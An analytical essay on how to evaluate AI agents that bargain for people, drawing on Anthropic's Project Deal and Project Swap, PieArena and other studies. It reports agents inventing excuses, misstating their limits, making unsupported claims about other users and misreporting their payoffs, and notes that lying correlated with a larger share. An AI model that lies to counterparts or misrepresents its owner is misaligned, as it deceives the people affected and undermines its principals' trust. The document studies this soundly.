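In the earlier bicycle example, the buyer's limit of 100 was given. A real buyer might tell an agent 100, then see the bicycle and think it worth 70. If the agent has paid 72, a tester who relies on the stated limit records a gain of 28, although the buyer has lost 2. Better bargaining would have helped a little, but the main mistake was the limit the buyer stated before the first offer. Liang and Xu could likewise write a firm's true patience into the prompt, but many real owners have probably never put a number on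 theirs.

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard, and when he collected it he found that it was exactly the model he already owned. The agent had matched his taste very well, but it had no information about what he owned and no way to ask him before buying. A second identical snowboard is worth much less to its owner than the first, yet the purchase could have looked like a success in a payoff table if the price was below his stated limit.

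Agents can also misrepresent their owners to other people. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and made up the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invention was harmless here and the dog outing went ahead, but in a price negotiation an agent with the same habit could invent a rival offer in its owner's name without the owner knowing.

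The experiment produced no count of such errors. Counting them required a record of people's preferences that didn't come from the agent, which Anthropic collected in Project Swap.

### Ranking ten books

For Project Swap, employees at six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away. In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) reports 201 participants. Each spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, then sent an agent to an open trading floor to exchange the book for someone else's. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, which let Anthropic check how well each agent had understood its owner.

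Ten books make 45 pairs, and an agent matches its owner on a pair when both rank the same book higher. Guessing would match on half of the pairs, or about 22, while the agents matched on 61%, or about 27. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

It may be, but an agent that accurate would still make many mistakes. If the errors are spread fairly evenly over the list, a rough calculation suggests that the agent's first choice would on average be about the owner's fourth. An agent could therefore win the book it wanted from a stubborn opponent, even though its owner would have preferred three others.

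Some of the 61% could also come from knowing which books are popular. An agent that ranked popular books first for everyone would probably beat 50% without learning anything about its owner. Scoring each agent against other people's rankings would show how much of the match came from the conversation.

Anthropic reports that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. To separate the effect of missing information from that of poor trading, one can calculate the best possible exchange twice, from the owners' rankings and from the agents' rankings, and score both by what the owners wanted. In an invented example, the best exchange scores 0.90 under the owners' rankings and 0.65 under the agents' rankings, while the actual trading scores 0.60. Missing information then accounts for 0.25 of the shortfall and poor trading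 for 0.05. If the real scores were similar, longer conversations between the agents and their owners might have helped the owners more than better negotiating.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar split in TERMS-Bench, where the unknown facts were about the counterpart. A bargaining agent has to learn about both its owner and its counterpart, but most tests provide the facts about the owner in the prompt.

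### Ruthless agents and better models

Half of the agents in Project Swap had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to care about whether everyone got a book they liked. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the instructions.

According to Loupia, ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while using Opus instead of Haiku improved results by 0.12. The cooperative agents took a lower-ranked book about twice as often as the ruthless ones. These results are better evidence than Project Deal's that the model matters more than the instructions, because Anthropic set the instructions itself and could repeat the trading many times.

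The reruns average out luck in the trading, such as who happened to make the first offer for a popular book. But each owner talked to Claude only once, so anything Claude misunderstood in those five minutes would affect every rerun. The sample is also still 201 people, even across dozens of markets, and nobody took home a book from the extra ones.

A bigger problem is that, as Loupia reports, Anthropic based the score on Claude's own ranking of the books for each person. An agent could therefore score well by getting a book that Claude expected its owner to like, even if the owner would not have liked it. If the score rises evenly with each place on the list, the 61% match implies that roughly a third of any improvement would carry over to the owner's ranking. The advantage of using Opus would shrink from 0.12 to about 0.04, and the advantage of ruthlessness from 0.02 to less than 0.01. Opus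 would still matter more, but an owner would not easily notice either difference.

The small advantage of ruthless agents may also depend on the mix of agents in the market. Half of the others had instructions to look after everyone, and some of the ruthless agents' gain could have come from books that these cooperative agents gave up. If every agent were ruthless, none would make such concessions, as in the earlier example of tough and soft agents.

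Both of Anthropic's markets were also fairly mild tests of bargaining. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and they could lose at most part of a $100 budget or an unwanted book. All the agents were versions of Claude, so the advantage of Opus over Haiku may not carry over to a market with models from many developers. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a model's strength within its own company's range didn't predict how it would do against other companies' models. Anthropic points out that it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive, and that companies would have different incentives from its volunteers, including an incentive to manipulate other people's agents.

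Agents might still fail even with good information about their owners. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four everyday tasks with simulated users, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Blocking the agents from ordering food until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again, so at least some of the failures came from agents not using information they already had.

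### The reported negotiating standards

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that there were not yet policy or legal frameworks for models that make deals on people's behalf. In October, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) that the company was consulting law firms about how such agents should behave. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish summary of that report, the information came from two people with knowledge of the matter, and Anthropic declined to comment. The report therefore describes ideas under discussion, not adopted rules.

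Anthropic reportedly wants to know how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome for the other side. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Anthropic calls this subject "negotiating norms". Agents could haggle over a product, settle a dispute with customer service or ask for a higher salary. One idea is for the user to sign a document that states the agent's task and the rules it has to follow. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its owner during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid.

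A duty to respect the other side's interests could conflict with getting the owner the best deal. In Project Swap, owners whose agents looked after everyone did only 0.02 worse on Anthropic's scale, but the same consideration in a salary negotiation could hurt an owner much more. A tester would have to know how much an agent is allowed to give away on purpose before calling a concession a mistake.

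Realtid also describes how Anthropic's report on Project Swap compares AI agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. The ten-book ranking is a small test of that kind. A signed document couldn't replace it, because the man with two snowboards could have signed his instructions in good faith and still ended up with the second one.

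## Inferring strategy from offers, messages and stated reasoning

In game theory, a strategy specifies what an agent would do in every situation that could arise. A transcript shows only what the agent did in the situations it actually faced, so two agents with very different strategies can produce identical transcripts.

Suppose the bicycle seller from earlier examples asks for 100, 90, 85 and then 82.50, while the buyer offers 50, 65, 72 and 76. At least three kinds of agent could be selling. One follows a fixed rule and makes each price cut half as large as the last. Another notices that the buyer's increases are shrinking, estimates that the buyer will stop near 80, and moves towards that price. Another imitates the people in its training data, who often haggle in shrinking steps. More negotiations with the same buyer wouldn't tell them apart, but a change in the situation might:

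| Change | Fixed rule | Model of the buyer | Imitation of haggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller learns that the buyer will pay up to 95 | Same offers | Holds out for nearly 95 | Probably similar offers |
| The payoffs stay the same, but an abstract number replaces the bicycle | Same offers | Same offers | Probably different offers |

Real agents may well combine all three, so the size of each change in behaviour matters too.

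### Fitting a curve to concessions

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tried to describe strategies by the shape of the offers. They used a house sale in which the seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models bargained with itself 100 times. The human data came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

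The researchers fitted a separate curve to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*),

where *y* is the offer at turn *x*. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so the curve can represent an agent that holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. Its centre is *d*, the full range of the concessions is twice the size of *b*, *a* sets how abruptly they come, and *c* shifts them earlier or later.

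The curve bends most sharply at two points that are 1.32/|*a*| turns apart. The rigidity index is the fraction of the negotiation outside that interval, or 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*) for a negotiation of *T* turns. With six turns, an agent with *a* = 1 scores 0.78 and one with *a* = 0.3 scores 0.27. (The published derivation solves the wrong equation, which would give 1.76, but 1.32 is the correct distance.)

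The index measures how much an agent bunches its concessions together, and ignores their size. A seller that comes down by $100 gets the same score as one that comes down by $10,000 with the same timing. These are the results for negotiations in ordinary language:

| | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
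| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the models fix on extreme prices whatever the situation, while people adapt. The index doesn't support their claim about the models, since every model was less rigid than people when buying. The conclusion is based mainly on the prices and on the curve's centre, which was $225,000 for all four models as buyers.

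The centre cannot be an opening offer, although the researchers interpret it as one. In the human data it was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers, and buyers who opened above the seller's price would have had a deal immediately. The negotiations lasted only about five or six turns, so each curve had four parameters to fit a handful of offers and could fit almost anything. The three bicycle sellers above would also have identical curves, because they made the same offers.

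Some of the deals at $225,000 have a simpler explanation. Sellers often revealed their limit early, against their instructions. That was the seller's mistake, and a buyer that then offered exactly that amount made good use of what it had learned.

### Changing the power or the story

In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues changed how much time pressure each side was under and how good its alternatives were. They also ran every version with and without details about the house and its neighbourhood. The price limits stayed the same. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars for two of the models:

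| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini, with details | GPT-4.1-mini, without | o4-mini, with details | o4-mini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 225.0 | 226.3 | 225.0 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 225.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 225.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

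An agent that reasoned about the other side's position should have charged more as a strong seller than as a weak one. GPT-4.1-mini got the same price either way, and o4-mini did better as a weak seller. This is the study's best evidence that the models ignored their bargaining power, and it doesn't depend on the curves.

The details about the house had a much larger effect on GPT-4.1-mini. They raised its median price by $5,000 to $8,800, which increased the seller's share of the surplus from zero to between 50% and 88%. A tester who used only one version of the prompt would have reached very different conclusions about the model depending on which version it was.

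Not all of this is an effect of the story, because the details included recent sale prices of similar homes. An agent that doesn't know the other side's limit can reasonably use those prices to estimate it. A cleaner test would keep every number and replace the house with, say, a painting.

### Games the model may have seen before

A model can also give a textbook answer without working it out, as Bianchi and colleagues suspected of GPT-4 in the ultimatum game. Changing the game's numbers partly tests for this. Liang and Xu's buyers matched the equilibrium share when both sides were equally patient, but got almost the same share when they were somewhat less patient than the seller. This could result from reproducing only the textbook case of two equally patient players, or from a tendency toward even splits.

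A modified ultimatum game could separate an agent that recites the usual answer from one that works out its payoff. In this version, the responder gets $3 for rejecting any offer, instead of nothing. The reciting agent would accept $1, while the calculating agent would refuse anything below $3. An agent that insists on an even split would refuse even $4.

Models may also recognize the cases in *PieArena*, which are adapted from business-school courses. In its screening test, a buyer wants to redevelop a well-known family's property in secret, while the seller insists on disclosure and permanent residential use. No deal can satisfy both. Of 232 models that ran reliably, 149 walked away in all six trials. That was the right decision, but a model could have learned it from published teaching notes on a similar case. Removing the seller's conditions but keeping the rest of the story would show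 which models still walked away.

### Telling an agent what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their counterparts, much as the seller in the first table learns the buyer's limit. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, colour and delivery date. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities.

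In some conditions, the agent's prompt included a ranking of the other side's priorities and advice on exploiting them, such as demanding something in return for every concession and leaving the other side just enough that it would accept. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side from 0 for the worst contract it could sign to 1 for the best.

| Informed side | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
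|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer did better. The seller did worse, which could be chance, but judging by the figures, the seller is unlikely to have gained much more than 0.01. In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016.

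The scores seem to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If failed negotiations count as zero, informing the seller lowered its average score from about 0.39 to 0.31 and left the buyer's at about 0.56.

Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the agents had understood the information by having a language model read the agents' private reasoning and list what each agent thought the other side wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five strongest priorities and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed buyers scored above 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers improved more slowly.

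This is weak evidence that the agents can model a counterpart, because the prompt repeated the ranking on every turn and an informed agent only had to copy it. Uninformed agents also beat chance, which is slightly stronger evidence, though it is easy to guess that a car seller wants a higher price. The result shows that an agent can write down the right facts and still fail to benefit from them. TERMS-Bench found a similar gap between having correct probabilities and using them.

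### Accommodating without trading

The agents' offers did have some connection with what they believed the other side wanted. Qwen's offers leaned towards this when it was the seller and away from it when it was the buyer. DeepSeek-R1's offers leaned towards it in both roles.

Part of the sellers' lean toward accommodation may come from the scoring, which appears to treat the middle of each side's allowed range as neutral. The middle of the seller's range was $40,000, and no buyer could pay more than $45,000, so most prices a buyer could accept would count as accommodating for the seller.

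Cosentino and colleagues also calculated what each agent gained for itself when it made a concession. They added up the changes in the agent's offer that went in the direction it thought the other side wanted, and counted the turn as a concession if the total was above zero. To measure the agent's own gain, they averaged how far the offer moved its top priorities in the direction it preferred. On concession turns, this gain was usually near zero or negative.

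An agent can haggle well and still fail the researchers' test, which expected a strategic agent to gain on its own priorities while conceding. A seller that lowered its price for a bicycle from 100 to 80 and sold it to a buyer with a limit of 82 would have bargained very well, but every price cut would count against it.

Their data on the other terms are more convincing. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the car's model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price than sellers who got their choice. The average difference was less than $1,000.

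The agents may have been imitating ordinary car sales, in which customers normally choose the options and dealers have little reason to care which interior they pick. These sellers, however, had instructions to care. A researcher could test this explanation by calling the seller A and the buyer B, replacing the options with letters, and seeing whether A still conceded. The prompts may also have contributed by telling agents that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers.

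The final price was much more closely correlated with the first price proposed than with how much either side cared about price. This suggests that the agents mostly adjusted from the opening number. But agents that open high may also bargain harder, so confirming this explanation would require randomly chosen opening prices.

### Students against GPT-5

*PieArena* reports much more favourable results. Students on an MBA negotiation course bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5, in one case over the price of a property and in another over a job offer with seven issues. Most of those who bargained over the property were not MBA students themselves, and few reported much experience.

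In 68 deals in which GPT-5 bought the property from a student, it took 60.3% of the surplus on average. The roles were never reversed, so some of its lead could come from an advantage in being the buyer. Having students bargain with each other over the same property would have shown how much of the surplus a student buyer gets.

In the job negotiation, the researchers assigned the roles at random, and the students had just had a lesson on bargaining over several issues. The students took 53.8% of the surplus in 40 deals (95% confidence interval 44.5% to 62.9%), which is consistent with either an even contest or a moderate advantage for them.

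In a different job negotiation, 23 pairs of students reached an average of 87.4% of the highest possible total surplus. GPT-5 reached 96.0% when bargaining with itself, compared with 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These results conflict less with those of Shah and colleagues than the two studies' conclusions suggest. The small models in the house sale are much weaker than GPT-5, and o4-mini, the one model in both studies, did badly in both. In *PieArena*, it reached 78.0% of the possible surplus at a high reasoning setting, significantly less than the students. Shah and colleagues also claim that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for this, and the range from 75.4% to 96.0% is evidence against it.

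The studies also measured different things. Shah and colleagues measured resemblance to people, while the comparison with students measured payoffs. In the house sale, a model that always settles at $225,000 takes the whole surplus as the buyer and none of it as the seller, so over both roles it averages half, the same as people who settle in the middle. An agent could do well on either measure without modelling its counterpart.

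### Ranking agents by their share

*PieArena* ranked 13 models by having them bargain with one another and estimating each one's skill from the shares it took. Counting only wins would treat a 51% share the same as a 90% share. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, also depend on the order in which the matches are played.

The ranking model adds the difference in skill to an effect for speaking first and an effect for the role. It then converts the sum, *z*, into an expected share with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns 0 into 50%. Suppose an agent is 0.4 more skilled than its opponent, and the buyer's role is worth 0.2. Ignoring who speaks first, the agent should get 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%, as the buyer and 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 55%, as the seller. Actual shares vary around these values according to a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for fractions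 between 0 and 1.

Without extra software, GPT-5 clearly led when agents bargained only over price, but the best models were too close to separate when agents bargained over several issues.

The ranking gives each model a single skill number, so it can't represent an agent that does well against soft opponents and badly against tough ones. It shows roughly how much an agent will get from an average opponent, but it doesn't show how the agent decides what to offer.

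### Adding a record and a plan

*PieArena* also tested software that adds private steps before each of the model's messages. The model first updates a record of the offers so far and its guesses about the other side's priorities and limits. It then writes a goal and tactics for the next message.

In one published example, a recruiter offered a $40,000 signing bonus, then lowered it to $25,000. The candidate, whose record listed $40,000 as the best offer so far, planned to get that amount back and asked for it in its next message.

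When models bargained with themselves, the software raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 80.0% to 90.3% of the possible surplus and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75.4% to 86.0%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were already above 95%, didn't change significantly. With the software, no model did significantly worse than the students.

Cosentino and colleagues had less success with a simpler aid. Before each offer, their agents had to name something to concede, something to demand in return and a package that combined the two. When both sides were informed, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one exchange, the two sides made proposals that each made sense alone but moved the trade-in value in opposite directions. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller replied with an offer of accessories if the trade-in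 went back to $5,000.

A likely reason for the difference is that the software in *PieArena* carried a record from one turn to the next. If so, some strategies that look poor are partly failures to keep track of the negotiation. But the software's prompts also gave bargaining advice, such as to open ambitiously and trade low-value issues for high-value ones, and the two studies used different models and cases. Giving agents the record without the advice would be a fairer test.

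### Identifying a false statement

In an experiment, the researcher sets limits such as a buyer's maximum price, so a language model can check each message against the sender's private instructions. *PieArena* counts three kinds of lie: an invented fact used as leverage, a false claim about the speaker's own limits or other private information, and a false claim about the rules. It doesn't count opinions, vague remarks or a speaker's mistakes in calculating its own payoff.

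In one negotiation over clearing storm debris, both sides misstated their limits. The homeowner, whose limit was $17,000, called a price of about $9,500 "truly my max", and the contractor, who would have accepted $7,000, described $8,875 as his absolute bottom line.

Other cases are less clear. The judge also flagged the contractor's remark that equipment rentals were running high, because his instructions didn't mention it. Someone playing a role has to make up a few details, and under the rule those details count as lies if the speaker uses them as leverage. The judge flagged a recruiter for calling one office location "non-negotiable" when the rules allowed others, although that could be a hard bargaining position.

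An agent's private values can show that its statement is false, but not that it meant to deceive. In a licensing negotiation, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 told its counterpart that walking away was worth $25 million to it, when the true figure was zero. The statement was counted as a lie, but its wording suggests the model had confused two numbers.

The lie rate is the number of lies per message. It was 0.40 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.34 for GPT-5.2, 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.11 for Grok 4. The rate also depended heavily on the game. Between negotiations over several issues and negotiations over price alone, it rose from 0.06 to 0.47 for o4-mini but fell from 0.48 to 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro. A single lie rate therefore doesn't describe well how honest a model is in general.

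Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly better terms. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent took about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. A more typical gap of 0.3 lies per message corresponds to about one point. The analysis controlled for which models were playing, but the lies may not have caused the gain, because an agent may lie more when it is already holding out for a larger share.

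*PieArena* also had a language model rate how suitable each agent would be for repeat business, based on its integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. Agents rated 0.1 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, about the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated models, took about 2.3 points less of the surplus. A principal that expects to deal with the same counterpart again might accept a smaller share, if real counterparts judge agents the same way.

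People make false claims too. Shah and colleagues report that o4-mini invented alternatives at a rate of 7%, GPT-4.1-nano at 5% and people at 3%. Differences this small may not mean much.

### Reasoning as evidence

An agent's private reasoning can help show intent. If the homeowner's agent had written that it could pay $17,000 but would claim $9,500 was its maximum, the false claim would clearly have been deliberate. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't intend to deceive, because an agent doesn't have to write down everything that affects its choice.

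Even correct reasoning may not drive an agent's offers. The reasoning and the offers can both depend on the same prompt, so a stated belief may match an offer without having caused it. In the car negotiations, the informed sellers wrote about the buyer's priorities but gained nothing from knowing them.

The payoff reports in *PieArena* provide some related numbers. At the end of a negotiation over several issues, each agent had to state what the deal was worth to it:

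| Model | Correct payoff reports | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 49.8% |
| Grok 3 | 15.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 46.2% |

Grok 3 usually reported its own payoff incorrectly but took as large a share as GPT-5.2, which was always correct. Across the same 3,270 deals, differences in accuracy between the two sides were almost unrelated to their shares. Only an exact figure counted as correct, so Grok 3 may often have been close. A tester who used its reported values to explain its decisions would still often have relied on wrong numbers.

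These figures don't measure how often an agent's reasoning determines its offers. To measure that, a researcher could stop an agent after it writes its reasoning, change "the buyer cares most about price" to "the buyer cares most about delivery", and let it continue. If the offer stays the same over many such changes, the stated belief probably had little influence. If the offer changes, the belief influenced it, though other things may have too.

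Some influences on an agent's decisions may never appear in its stated reasoning. An agent might explain its final price entirely by the buyer's priorities even though the opening price had a larger effect. Rerunning the negotiation with different opening prices could reveal this, but reading more of the agent's reasoning wouldn't. Like answers to a personality questionnaire, stated reasoning is most useful as a source of hypotheses to check against what the agent does.
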